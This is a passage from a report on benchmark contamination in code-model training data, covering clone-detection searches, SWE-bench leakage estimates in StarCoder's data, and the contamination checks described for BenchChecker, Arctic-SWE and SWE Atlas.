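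No search with a dedicated cross-language detector seems to have been published as of December 2026, though one could give a better answer. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not seen anyone apply clone detectors to the huge corpora used for pretraining. They chose MinHash partly because many of the best detectors need training examples similar to the data they will search, and researchers usually test them on Java. They do mention an earlier study by López and colleagues that used a clone detector to compare three benchmarks with the training data of small models such as CodeBERT. Yang, Lin and colleagues extracted matching Java and Python functions from open pretraining data to build translation tests rather than to look for benchmark solutions.

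Developers' own checks do not fill this gap. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks. The developers removed matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. They found contamination to be rare, affecting at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, but they say the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. The rate per task can also be high even when the rate per document is low. In a dataset of ten million documents, 0.026% is 2,600 documents, enough to include every HumanEval task more than 15 times.

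### Repository-level benchmarks

In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The original fix is part of the project's public history, so a training corpus can contain it even if nobody copied the benchmark into the corpus.

Zhou and colleagues found 220 of about 2,500 SWE-bench items (8.7%) in StarCoder's training data, and 53 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (10.6%). MinHash flagged 2,175 pairs for SWE-bench, but the human judges confirmed only 221. The researchers attribute the overlap to StarCoder's training on GitHub issues, where users report problems. But they say they searched only source-code files, so some of the matches may be code from the projects. A single leakage rate does not show whether the training data contained the report, the faulty code or the fix, which matters a great deal for a benchmark of this kind.

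Research from 2026 mostly examines whether a whole project was in the training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) presents a tool that estimates this for bug-fixing benchmarks without querying the model under test. The researchers checked its estimates against the list of projects in The Stack v2. The tool scored above 0.9 for SWE-bench Verified, Multi-SWE-bench and BugsInPy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

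The tool wrongly flagged a business application that reused standard code from Spring, a popular Java framework, because this code contained unusual names such as `AuthorizationScope`. Clone detectors make similar false matches. Even when the tool correctly flags a project, the corpus may contain only a version from before the fix, in which case the model was trained on the faulty code but not the solution.

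*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper about a coding agent, describes a simpler check. It compares three sets of training tasks with SWE-bench Verified, first by task identifier and then by project. No identifiers matched, but the paper notes that this is weak evidence because the tasks' sources write identifiers in different formats that could never match. The more useful comparison, by project, found that only one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified appeared in the training tasks. This was Flask, a Python tool for building websites. Two of the sets contained one Flask task each, and neither was the Flask task in the benchmark.

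Other developers look at what the model writes. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged problems from its main scores. *SWE Atlas* also compared successful solutions to its own tasks with the original code changes. It did not find the pattern of near-identical results that would have suggested models were reciting what they had seen, but it accepts that this does not rule out contamination.

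None of these checks searches training data for a fix that someone has rewritten. A fix from Flask could also appear in a separately maintained copy of Flask, in another Python framework with the same fault, or in a version for another language. The comparison in *Arctic-SWE* would miss the fix in any of these projects if the project had a different name.
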